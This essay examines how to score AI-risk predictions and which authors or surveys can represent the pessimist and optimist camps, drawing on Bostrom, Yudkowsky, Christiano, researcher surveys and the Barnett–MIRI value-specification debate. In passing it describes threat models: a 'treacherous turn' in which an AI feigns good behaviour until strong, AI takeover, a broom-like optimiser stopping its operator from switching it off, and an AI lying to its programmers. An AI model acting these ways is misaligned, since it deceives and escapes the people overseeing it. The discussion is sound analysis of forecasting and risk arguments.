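Bostrom's 2014 book is the obvious candidate for a judge who wants one pessimist text. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) found three features in its argument. The first is that the danger comes from the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue the goals people want. The second is that the AI's abilities increase in a sudden jump. The third is Bostrom's conclusion from these that an existential catastrophe, one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future, was likely.

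Much of the argument depends on the jump in abilities. Bostrom thought that one AI might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take control of the world. It could hardly gain such a lead if rival AIs were nearly as capable. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong. Shah, summarising Adamczewski's essay, pointed out that if abilities grew gradually, people would presumably see weaker AIs try to deceive them and fail.

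*Superintelligence* has the best claim to be the most influential pessimist text, at least for the few years after it came out. Garfinkel still called it the main work arguing that an accident with AI could derail civilisation, and named Yudkowsky's essays as the main source before it. He was speaking to effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort will do the most good and supplied much of the field's money and staff. But the field was still tiny, with fewer than 100 people in the world, by Garfinkel's guess, working on the safety or governance of AI with its very long-term effects in mind.

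A judge therefore has to decide whose actions matter, and when. Before 2014 the most influential text was probably something by Yudkowsky. In 2018 Christiano published a post arguing against a fast rise, which seems to have changed many minds among people who already worried about AI. Many AI researchers knew the case only from summaries, and Garfinkel had the impression that perhaps most of them found it implausible. He illustrated the standard story with a factory owner who tells a superintelligent AI to maximise paperclip production, after which it takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. A researcher who heard only that story was influenced by it, not by Bostrom's several hundred pages of argument.

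It is harder to say whether the book was also the strongest text. It was the most detailed, and Adamczewski found that the arguments that became prominent later were generally less detailed. But a more detailed argument can also rest on more assumptions, any of which could be false. Christiano and Katja Grace, who studies how AI is likely to develop, dropped the assumption of a sudden jump. They argued that if advanced AIs spread through the economy before anyone has solved the alignment problem, human values will gradually lose their influence over the future.

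Christiano and Grace assume less than Bostrom, but they also conclude less. According to Adamczewski, they seemed undecided about whether the harm would count as existential. An obvious question is why people wouldn't fix the problem early, while the AIs were still weak. Shah replied that noticing a fault doesn't make it easy to fix, and that people might keep using a slightly misaligned AI because it was good enough to be useful. A judge who wants believable premises will probably prefer Christiano and Grace, while one who wants a worked-out route to catastrophe will probably prefer Bostrom. Anyone choosing now should suspect that hindsight makes Christiano and Grace look stronger, because AI models have improved gradually for years.

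The book's claim to be typical is the weakest, at least by 2019. Early that year Richard Ngo attended a conference on making advanced AI beneficial, and was struck by how differently the people there explained their concern. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), he set out six arguments and maintained that a person could believe any one of them without believing the others:

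- An AI that maximises almost any goal will seize control, because nobody can write down exactly what humans value. Ngo called this the main thesis of Yudkowsky and Bostrom when they founded the field.
- Even if people knew exactly what they wanted, they wouldn't know how to make an AI that tries to do it. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet humans want many other things.
- Companies and countries that slow down to make their AIs safe will lose to those that don't, until AIs with other values control most resources. Ngo took this one from Christiano.
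- No human is safe with absolute power either, so an AI that faithfully carries out one person's values might still produce a terrible future.
- People could use obedient AIs to invent weapons, hack infrastructure or keep a dictator in power.
- AI will change the world so much that it is worth trying to steer, even if nobody knows quite what will go wrong.

A judge who used *Superintelligence* to establish what the people at that conference expected would be wrong about many of them. Garfinkel later claimed that a sudden rise was arguably the central premise of the classic case. That could be correct about Bostrom and Yudkowsky and still be a poor guide to the pessimists of 2019. Shah's main reason for working on AI safety was close to the last of Ngo's six arguments, and it doesn't require a sudden rise.

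These essays are weaker evidence than they seem. Adamczewski wrote that many of his ideas originally came from Garfinkel, Ngo cited Garfinkel's talk, and both Ngo and Adamczewski thanked Shah for his help. They were reporting from one small circle, and none of them counted how many people held each view. Ngo also later decided that the first three items on his list and part of the sixth were aspects of a single argument. Whether the pessimists of 2019 look divided therefore depends partly on how finely a judge separates their reasons.

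The essays also don't establish that the camp had once agreed. A commenter on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* thought there must have been people in 2010 who mainly feared that bad people would use AI. On this view, the field had begun to count as members people who had held this fear all along. An early participant told Ngo that several of the "new" arguments were old ones that nobody had written up clearly. Garfinkel had similarly said that in 2018 many people's real reasons for concern existed only in private conversations or in their heads. If so, the typical view may not have appeared in any text, and a judge who relies on published writing will substitute a less typical one.

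Ngo and Garfinkel both considered it a warning sign when a community keeps its conclusion while its reasons change. Garfinkel called this "justification drift" and thought it might mean that people were reasoning towards a conclusion they already wanted. A judge who replaces *Superintelligence* with the best argument from 2019 would hide any such drift.

But a camp with several reasons for its view isn't necessarily confused. Ngo, crediting the idea to the researcher Beth Barnes, imagined people in the 1930s who worried about nuclear weapons. Some might have feared deliberate use and others an accident, a war brought on by political instability, or a chain reaction far larger than anyone expected. Their overall worry would have been reasonable. Yet a judge in 1950 would have called them wrong if he chose the runaway chain reaction to represent their view, and right if he chose deliberate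 use.

### What one author's "main argument" is

It can be just as hard to choose a text that represents a single author. In November 2021 Shah drafted a newsletter summary of a long written debate between Yudkowsky and Ngo, and sent it to both of them to check. He wrote that Yudkowsky's "main argument" was that people will keep improving AI until some system can make plans that change the whole world. Developers select such systems for what they can do, which doesn't determine what goals their plans serve. Most goals give a system reasons to survive and gain power, so on this argument we should expect catastrophe.

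Yudkowsky asked people to stop describing things as his "main argument" unless he had done so himself. He suggested "His argument in the dialogue with Richard Ngo" instead, because he had tailored his answers there to Ngo's questions and would have emphasized different points if asked different questions.

Shah thought this was fair, but still wanted to know whether the argument was one of several separate reasons for expecting doom or the main reason, in a form adapted to Ngo. Refuting it would matter a great deal if it was the main reason, but would hardly change Yudkowsky's mind if it was one of several. A judge of predictions needs the same information, because a failed forecast counts heavily against an author only if the author's view depended on it. Yudkowsky's objection was reasonable, but if authors could always say afterwards that the failed argument wasn't the main one, no failed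 argument would ever count against them.

Shah had also written that catastrophe would follow unless people found a way to constrain the goals of an AI's plans, and Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think about the problem in those terms. Ngo rejected a line Shah had written on his behalf, which implied that humans wouldn't carry out a limited AI's plan to destroy the world, because he thought plenty of them would. Shah was an expert who was trying to be fair and could ask both men what they meant. Someone working from blog posts from 2008 will probably make more mistakes of this kind, and they may go uncorrected.

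Historians of philosophy have argued about this problem for decades. In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, Skinner (1969) complained that scholars gave the classic writers a coherence "which they may never have attained". Once a scholar sets out to find Rousseau's "fundamental thought", it no longer seems to matter that he wrote about quite different subjects over several decades. Scholars call John Locke a liberal, although he defended a markedly authoritarian position in his early works. Skinner wrote that "Locke at thirty is evidently not yet 'Locke'". Similarly, Yudkowsky at 20 did not yet hold the views he is now known for.

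Skinner also objected to praising writers for "anticipating" ideas they had never heard of, and to blaming them for failing at things they hadn't attempted. His rule that "failing presupposes trying" is useful for scoring forecasts. Yudkowsky declined to predict the path of a hard takeoff in numbers, so a judge can fault him for being vague but can't mark a number wrong. The objection to anticipations takes more care to apply, since a forecast can come true for reasons its author never imagined. Such a forecast is still correct if later events match what its author meant to predict.

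Taken too far, Skinner's warning would stop a judge from comparing any two things an author wrote. Bevir (1997), in *Mind and Method in the History of Ideas*, replied that historians should begin by presuming that a writer's beliefs fit together. People can want things that conflict, such as to eat chocolate and to protect their teeth, but something is wrong with a person who believes that a room is both square and round. Bevir thought Skinner attended to what writers were trying to do with each text and neglected their beliefs, which can't vary as freely. He meant this only as a starting presumption, and accepted that in actual historical work he and Skinner differed by degree.

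The presumption that an author's statements are consistent is strongest when they were written at about the same time. What Yudkowsky told Ngo in late 2021 probably fits with what he was telling other people that autumn, even if the emphasis differed. A judge would need some evidence that he still believed a post from 2008 before combining it with the 2021 statements into one theory and scoring that theory.

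## Whether one author can stand for a camp

After establishing what an author believed, a judge must decide whether to attribute that belief to anyone else. Authors can make this harder by speaking for others. In September 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned and accused the leading AI developers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, backed the researcher and said that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent, but he gave this as his own view. Anyone who scores that figure in 2036 can treat it as Hubinger's prediction, but would need more evidence than the word "we" to attribute it to his colleagues.

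A prediction can fairly count for or against people other than its author if they endorsed it, if it follows from premises they shared with the author, or if they deferred to the author on that subject. Any one of these conditions is enough, but each applies in fewer cases than it seems to.

The simplest reason to attribute one author's prediction to others is that they endorsed it. A colleague of Yudkowsky's who wrote that FOOM was likely, before the outcome was known, shares the credit or blame for that prediction. But someone who praised his essays or took a job at his institute may have agreed with only half of what he wrote, so the judge has to find an endorsement of the particular claim.

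People can share an author's premises without sharing the conclusion, because most people consider their premises likely rather than certain. Suppose an author and a reader both think there is a 70 per cent chance that AI will learn to redesign itself, and a 70 per cent chance that the result would be sudden. The probability that both are true can be as low as *P*(A) + *P*(B) − 1, which here is 40 per cent, so the reader can consistently accept both premises as likely and still think a sudden leap unlikely.

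People can also defer partially. A newcomer who would have put the chance of doom at 10 per cent might give Yudkowsky's estimate, say 99 per cent, a weight of 0.3 in an average. The newcomer's estimate would then be 0.3 × 99 + 0.7 × 10, or about 37 per cent. A judge who attributed Yudkowsky's 99 per cent to the newcomer would be off by more than 60 percentage points. People can also defer on some subjects but not others, and can stop deferring over time.

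### MIRI's writers and the other pessimists

MIRI's writers are the natural choice to represent the pessimists. They developed and spread many of the early arguments when hardly anyone else was writing about AI risk at length. Garfinkel wrote his post because newcomers seemed to be taking Yudkowsky's estimates on trust, so Yudkowsky's writing is a reasonable guide to what those newcomers thought.

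Christiano is a good person to use in checking whether Yudkowsky can stand for the pessimists, because he shared Yudkowsky's worry and knew his arguments well. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) with 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement.

The agreements are substantial. Christiano thought powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He thought dangerous systems might arrive soon, and that experts might not agree they were dangerous until it was late. He expected AI to make the world unrecognisable within years of first having a large effect on it, and saw a real chance that this would take only months. He also thought no existing plan for making AI safe was particularly likely to work without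 a lot of revision.

Many of the disagreements are about how this would happen. Christiano considered Yudkowsky's expectation of sharp jumps in ability "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He expected AI to improve itself by doing research much as people do, and to get better at this gradually, with no single point at which it became smart enough to improve itself. He argued that by the time one system could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other systems would already have transformed research or killed everyone by more ordinary means. He thought researchers could learn a lot from experiments on weaker systems, although nothing would force them to solve the problem before they built stronger ones.

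He also thought natural selection was a weak analogy for training an AI, because people can shape training deliberately. Animal breeding seemed to him a closer analogy. He thought that if someone had bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, they would quite likely have turned out that way, at least within the present range of human behaviour.

A judge can therefore attribute to both men the claim that AI might take control of the world, but only Yudkowsky predicted FOOM. Christiano shared his expectation that AI would speed up AI research, but not his conclusion that this would cause a leap. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes Christiano's answer that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it.

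Christiano, too, saw no particular reason to defer to Yudkowsky "at all" on what a workable plan for survival looks like. He thought Yudkowsky had wrongly predicted that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, which they later found, and that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. He added that if Yudkowsky had been making concrete predictions for the past ten years, Yudkowsky would have lost many of them to people more like Christiano. That is a guess about hypothetical bets, and it fits badly with Christiano's complaint elsewhere in the list that Yudkowsky's record is "impossible to assess".

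Christiano would be no safer as a spokesman than Yudkowsky. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he agreed with an interviewer that his estimate of the expected loss from badly aligned AI, roughly 10 per cent, was lower than that of "lots of people who care about AI risk".

The comments under Christiano's list give some idea of who agreed with him. One commenter said they would have agreed with almost every item even without knowing who wrote it. Another had written a private list of disagreements when Yudkowsky's essay appeared, and found eleven points on both lists, including doubts about Yudkowsky's arguments for a fast rise. Yudkowsky asked why that list had been private, and whether people had worried about how others would receive their disagreement until Christiano spoke up.

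If some pessimists disagreed with Yudkowsky but hadn't said so publicly, a judge who looked for objections before Christiano's list appeared would have found too few and concluded that Yudkowsky spoke for more people than he did. People's silence is poor evidence that they agree, especially in a small field where they know one another. But the comments on Christiano's list can't show what most pessimists thought, because people who liked the list had more reason to reply to it.

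### Asking the pessimists directly

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a two-question survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. They were at MIRI, the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, research centres in Oxford and Berkeley, and the funder Open Philanthropy, or had recently left OpenAI. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough technical research on AI safety. He also asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people who deployed them intended.

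Forty-four people replied, about 38 per cent of those asked. The median answer was 20 per cent to the question about research and 30 per cent to the one about AI's behaviour, and the means were about 30 and 40 per cent. Individual answers varied widely. One person answered about 2 per cent to both questions, and another answered 98 and 96 per cent.

Five respondents said they worked at MIRI. Their median answer to the question about AI's behaviour was 70 per cent, compared with 26 per cent among people who named any other employer. A judge who used MIRI's staff to represent the camp's level of alarm would therefore have overstated it two- to threefold. But the five were too few to explain the high average, since leaving them out lowers the mean only from about 40 to about 35 per cent.

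MIRI's staff also differed among themselves. Bensinger reported a mean of 80 per cent for the five and the median of 70. Since nobody can answer more than 100 per cent, two of the five must have answered around 90 per cent or higher, and two others between about 60 and 70 per cent. Someone at 95 per cent gives humanity a 5 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, while a colleague at 70 per cent gives it a 30 per cent chance, six times as large.

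Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, was close to Yudkowsky on both the arguments and the numbers. One reader of Garfinkel's post thought that anyone weighing Yudkowsky's estimates should consider this, since Soares had entered the field much later and was at least as able. Another replied that it was weak independent evidence, because MIRI was unlikely to appoint a director who disagreed, and that there was a lot of disagreement at other levels. That is a fair reason not to count Soares as independent evidence, but he still endorsed the view.

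Even Bensinger, who works in the field, misjudged his colleagues' views. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80 per cent of the safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the two university centres would see more than a 10 per cent chance of a permanent and drastic loss because of unsolved technical problems. On the closest question in his survey, 11 of the 19 researchers from those organisations (58 per cent) did. He thought that the field had partly changed since 2017, but also that the result cast some doubt on his original claim. A judge who reads a few of the field's famous essays is unlikely to do better.

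Another survey of much the same field gave lower numbers. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) approached 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and heard from 75. The mean estimate of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23 per cent and the median 10 per cent, although their definition included deliberate misuse, which should have raised the figure. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer was from MIRI. Bensinger also pointed out that respondents chose from fourteen options below 10 per cent and only two above 90, which may have nudged them towards low answers. His own wording was loose in a different way, because he would have counted the loss of a tenth of the future's potential as drastic and some of his readers wouldn't have.

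The typical safety researcher in 2020 or 2021 put the risk somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent, depending on who asked and how. *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* objects that people who work on long-term AI are a self-selected group. That is a good reason not to treat their average as the true risk, but the surveys can still show what the camp believed, because the camp consists of those people.

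### Marcus and Hanson as doubtful optimists

Gary Marcus is a poor representative of people who thought AI was safe. He doubted deep learning, but he has also campaigned for governments to regulate AI. In a June 2023 interview in the Taipei Times, he said he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios weren't concrete. But he worried that people were building AI systems they couldn't control very well. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus recalled that by May 2025 he thought some kind of catastrophe likely and human extinction "vanishingly unlikely", and explained why he had since become more worried.

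An author who now thinks an AI catastrophe is likely is a pessimist by most definitions, so his mistakes about deep learning shouldn't count against the alignment optimists. But his later worries don't make his 2018 paper a pessimist text, since he dismissed fears of an apocalypse at the time.

Marcus is a better representative of the capability sceptics, but many people were more sceptical than he was. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports votes from a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research. Of the 123 people who answered, 41 per cent thought machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent thought it would take more than 50 years. Marcus claimed only that deep learning would need help to reach human-like AI, not that such AI was impossible.

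Marcus also didn't claim that larger models would stop improving. In 2022 he accepted that GPT-3, one of OpenAI's language models, was better than GPT-2, and offered to bet that he would still find many reasoning errors in GPT-4. Scott Alexander, who thought Marcus was wrong about deep learning, turned the bet down because he also expected Marcus to find them. Someone who had expected no further progress would have a much worse record than Marcus, and a judge who scored only Marcus would miss that record.

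Robin Hanson looks more like an alignment optimist, because he expected gradual change in which no single AI would get far ahead. But people disagree about how much danger he saw, and the estimates they attribute to him range from under 1 per cent to about 30 per cent. Yann LeCun thought the probability of catastrophe was effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). If the higher figure for Hanson is correct, he was about as worried as the median respondent in Bensinger's survey, and he can't represent LeCun's view of the risk.

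Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploads, copies of human brains running on computers, and wrote a book about the world they would create. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than uploading. This counts against Hanson, but it needn't count against other people who expected gradual progress, which doesn't depend on uploads. Christiano, now the best known of them, revisited some of Hanson's arguments in 2018. He predicted that world output, which currently takes about 25 years to double, would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. His forecast doesn't depend on uploads, and he is a pessimist, so if it comes true, it won't be a success for the alignment optimists alone.

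### What Etzioni asked the experts

Quoting prominent people is a common way to show what experts think. When the technologist Elon Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates of Microsoft were warning about AI, *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) responded with the views of people who worked in the field. One was Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. He argued that people who feared AI were confusing intelligence with autonomy, since a system can be intelligent without having a will of its own. Such quotations show that some researchers were unworried, but not how many.

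Etzioni then looked for evidence about the group, as a good judge should. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for long and significant contributions to the field. The question, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and ended, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

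Eighty Fellows, or 41 per cent, answered. None chose the next ten years, six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and, as BioEdge reported at the time, concluded that 92 per cent of respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. According to the subtitle of his article, few of "the people who should really know" believed AI was a threat to humanity.

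Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone whether AI was a threat. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016) revealed that Russell was one of the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted one of the best-known pessimists as unworried. Dafoe and Russell also quoted Bostrom's statement that it was "no part of the argument" of his book that a big breakthrough was near. They added that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

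The conclusion here doesn't follow from the shared premises. To conclude from a distant date that there is no need to worry, a person has to believe that distant dangers don't matter, and the Fellows weren't asked about that. Only the 20 who answered "never" came close to ruling out a threat from superintelligence. Etzioni himself didn't fully hold this belief, since he told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 to 100 years.

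In a short reply, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He defended his survey as unique data and left the remaining differences for time to resolve. The survey did provide useful data about timing, so it was evidence about the capability sceptics. He could have tested his argument by asking the Fellows whether they thought intelligence and autonomy were separate.

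Dafoe and Russell's counter-evidence was more relevant but thin. They pointed out that Bostrom and Vincent Müller had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about risk, and that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. But only 29 replied, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people, and the 15 per cent combines ordinary bad outcomes with catastrophe. On average, the 29 gave existential catastrophe only an 8 per cent chance.

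The full survey gives a higher figure because Müller and Bostrom approached three other groups in 2012 and 2013. The mean estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was 24 per cent among people who had attended conferences on general AI, 18 per cent among people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 6 per cent among members of a Greek association of AI researchers. The average for all 170 respondents was 18 per cent. But 65 per cent of the general-AI group replied and only 10 per cent of the Greek one, so the most worried group supplied 42 per cent of the answers although it made up 20 per cent of the people asked. Weighting each group by the number of people asked would lower the average to about 12 per cent.

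### The 2016 survey that did ask about risk

Dafoe also worked on a larger survey, which Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran in May and June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. One question was what the long-run effect on humanity would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median probabilities were 5 per cent for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, 10 per cent for a bad one, 25 per cent for a good one and 20 per cent for an extremely good one.

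Most researchers expected things to go well or fairly well, yet the median answer gave a 5 per cent chance of something like extinction, so neither Etzioni's headline nor a pessimist's fits these answers well. A judge should be careful when comparing that figure with Müller and Bostrom's, because they reported means, and a few very worried people can pull a mean far above the median. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was again 5 per cent, but the mean was 14.4 per cent, according to PrivacyTools.

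| People asked | Replies | What they answered about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Four groups of AI researchers and theorists, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 | Existential catastrophe: mean 18% |
| AAAI Fellows, 2016 | 80 of 193 | Nothing, since Etzioni asked only about dates |
| Machine-learning authors, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 | Extremely bad outcome: median 5% |
| Safety and governance researchers, 2020 | 75 of 135 | Existential catastrophe: median 10%, mean 23% |
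| People working on long-term AI risk, 2021 | 44 of about 117 | Drastic loss from AI not doing what people intended: median 30%, mean about 40% |

Grace and her colleagues also tested one author's argument on the whole group by showing some respondents a passage by Russell. He argued that it is very hard to write down what humans value, and that a capable system would try to keep itself running and gather resources to complete its task. He also argued that if the system's objective depends on only *k* of the *n* things it can affect, it will often push the other *n* − *k* to extremes, including some that people care about. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

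Seventy per cent thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63 per cent considered it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in the field. A writer could accurately quote the first figure to show that AI researchers agreed with Russell, or the second to show that they didn't. Russell can stand for most of these researchers on whether the problem was real, but not on how urgent it was.

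The idea behind FOOM got less support. The researchers asked about a mild version, which leaves out the claim that the leap would happen inside one AI. In this version, AI takes over nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. Only 29 per cent thought the argument for this was likely to be correct, while half thought it unlikely. The two answers clearly didn't go together, though people who knew pessimism mainly through Yudkowsky might have expected them to.

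AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) explains why such figures were needed. It was hard to tell from public statements alone whether worried researchers were "a loud minority" or the visible part of a much larger group. The researchers didn't know either. More than half guessed that their view of when human-level AI would arrive was not much different from the typical researcher's, although the answers varied widely.

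Surveys have faults too. Grace and her colleagues asked when machines would do every task better than humans, and the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance within 45 years. When they asked a nearly equivalent question, about machines doing every job, the figure was 122 years. A judge who assigns a date to "AI researchers" in 2016 can therefore be off by decades because of how a question was worded. Nearly four in five of the people they contacted also didn't reply. Machine-learning researchers include pessimists and optimists of both kinds, so their combined answers can show how common a view was in the field but not what either camp predicted.

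### What one author can establish

One text is enough to disprove a claim that nobody saw something coming. Yudkowsky, for example, was warning about AI long before most researchers took the subject seriously. An author can also show what the camp's shared belief logically requires. Anyone who thinks AI might overpower humanity must also think it might become extremely capable, so a permanent halt in AI's progress would have counted against every pessimist. But the shared belief requires little else, and Bostrom and Russell both expected a serious danger without expecting it soon.

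Judges need evidence about the whole group to attribute a probability, date or mechanism to a camp. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that AI would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of matching them. The mean answer was 62 per cent, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. A judge who picked one respondent at random would typically miss the group's average by about 35 points, while an average of 170 random answers would typically miss by 35/√170, or about three. The authors judges quote are probably less representative than a random respondent, since people tend to become well known for strong opinions.

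A judge can score an author's followers by the author's predictions if there is evidence that they relied on those predictions at the time. This would cover a newcomer who changed careers in 2022 because of Yudkowsky's estimates, but it wouldn't cover Christiano.

There is no evidence of what pessimists as a group believed about much of what people argue about now. The surveys of safety researchers date from 2020 and 2021, when the field was larger and more varied than in 2008, and the earlier surveys went to AI researchers in general. None covered Yudkowsky's picture of a small team with a few deep insights. A judge can score that picture against Yudkowsky and anyone who repeated it at the time, but has no good grounds for scoring it against the pessimists as a whole.

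## Choosing among MIRI's texts on specifying human values

A judge who scores only MIRI still has to choose among its texts, even though MIRI is a small organisation whose best-known writers mostly agree with one another. In 2023, three of them argued at length with a critic about what they had said on value specification, and both sides quoted MIRI's own publications.

The critic was the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, who wrote *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). GPT-4 followed directions and kept within moral limits fairly well, and people had begun to ask whether this should lead Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger to see alignment as easier than they had thought. Barnett thought it probably should.

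### What Barnett claimed

Barnett argued that MIRI's writers had expected it to be hard to give a computer an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. GPT-4 usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said. He concluded that this problem was easier than MIRI had portrayed it, though he didn't think GPT-4 had completely solved it.

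He expressly did not claim that MIRI thought an AI would fail to understand human values, nor did he claim that GPT-4 cares about them. Understanding, specifying and caring are easy to confuse. Suppose you ask an AI to get your mother out of a burning building. The AI understands you if it can predict that you want her alive and unhurt. Its programmers have specified what you want if they have a function they can query that gives a low score to throwing her out of a window. The AI cares if it chooses its actions to get the outcome you want. An AI could understand you perfectly and still lie or stay silent when its programmers asked about your values, so its understanding wouldn't give them a function they could use. They could also have an excellent function and not know how to make an AI pursue it.

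Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected trouble in getting an AI to care about human values. He rejected the claim that this was the only difficulty its writers had expected, because he thought they had also expected trouble in specifying those values.

Barnett couldn't find a short, clear definition of the specification problem in MIRI's work, so he took one from Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many pages on alignment. Its entry on "value identification" described the problem as pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent. Bensinger pointed out that the entry was a three-sentence stub. He couldn't tell from it whether the outcomes were to be pinpointed in the agent's beliefs or in its goals, and a search of MIRI's website for the phrase found nothing. Barnett's definition is sensible, but MIRI's writers hadn't used the term consistently enough for anyone to look up its meaning.

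### The texts he used

The oldest is Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. It describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that grants wishes by changing the probabilities of events. Your mother is in a burning building and you wish for her to be far from its centre, so the device throws her out. If you add that she must survive, she might survive with terrible burns. Yudkowsky concluded that a genie is safe only if it shares the values that led to the wish. He described the difficulty in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A program that reproduced all your judgements would be finite but long. Barnett inferred that the task was to specify your ordinary judgement, which your brain already contains, rather than an ideal morality that people can barely glimpse.

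In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect alignment to be hard, and told a fable about programmers who give an AI the wrong utility function, with disastrous results. Barnett used the talk to argue that MIRI had treated specification as one of the main reasons alignment would be hard.

Soares began a 2017 talk with the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional AI. In a simplified version, the broom chooses the action *a* that maximises its expected score, *E*[*U* | *a*], where *U* is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. A broom that is 99.9 per cent sure the cauldron is full can raise its expected score from 0.999 to 0.9999 by fetching more water. *U* contains no term for a wet floor, so flooding the room doesn't lower the score. If the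 broom is clever enough to see that Mickey might switch it off before the cauldron is full, it also has a reason to stop him.

Soares said that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He thought the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in making sure the part of the system that maximises is properly connected to the resulting function. This is probably Barnett's best evidence, because Soares distinguished specifying values from making a system care about them and asked for work on both.

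Barnett and Soares each quoted Soares's 2016 paper on value learning to support their side. Barnett quoted the remark that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Soares replied by quoting the abstract, where he had written that a machine clever enough to understand what its designers wanted "would not necessarily act as intended". Both quotations are accurate and compatible, since extracting preferences and acting on them could both be hard.

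MIRI's 2017 technical agenda is also mixed. It describes writing out people's full intentions in a machine-readable form as implausible, if not impossible, even for simple tasks. But it also proposes that an AI could learn values from data, much as a system can learn to recognise cats from examples even though nobody can write down a rule that identifies them in pictures. A judge who reads only the first passage will think GPT-4 proved the agenda wrong, while one who reads both may think GPT-4 did roughly what MIRI had hoped for. The agenda also warns that understanding people's values wouldn't be enough, since people who understand evolution still use contraceptives.

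Barnett found a stronger statement on another Arbital page, which he assumed Yudkowsky had written. Its author wanted a function that would take a physical description of the universe and return the universe's true value, and thought that having one would probably solve "the whole problem". The author added that, as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for how to get one.

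MIRI's defenders often sum up its position with the title of an essay by Bensinger, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Bensinger wrote in it that a sufficiently intelligent AI should be able to predict human behaviour precisely. But Barnett pointed out that the genie maximises exactly the utility function its programmers gave it, and doesn't care what they meant. They can't just tell it to adopt better values once it is clever enough to work out what those are, because they would have to put that instruction into code too. One commenter thought that if Barnett was right, the title was misleading. Barnett's point makes the essay weaker evidence that MIRI worried only about whether an AI would care what humans want.

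### Which texts are central

Yudkowsky began his reply to Barnett by distinguishing what an AI predicts from what it prefers. Like the other MIRI writers who replied, he didn't begin with the passages Barnett had quoted. (One commenter wondered whether the reply was really Yudkowsky's, because the account had posted only one comment, but another found a tweet that seemed to confirm it.) He wrote that he had never since 1996 expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part was shaping its preferences, and that he had written about the complexity of wishes because it made that part harder. He compared progress in prediction to making better ball-bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need them if anyone could build it, but having the bearings is no reason to expect that anyone will.

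Soares first said he thought Barnett had misunderstood him and that he hadn't chosen the name "value learning". He then quoted his own abstract. Bensinger said he would go through Barnett's quotations in detail, because a denial from MIRI's staff wouldn't persuade readers who suspected MIRI of rewriting its history. That was the right approach, and it produced the most useful exchange. Barnett explained again that he meant a function people could query, not an AI's private understanding. Bensinger said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem. Barnett then asked him to explain the Arbital passage about solving "the whole problem".

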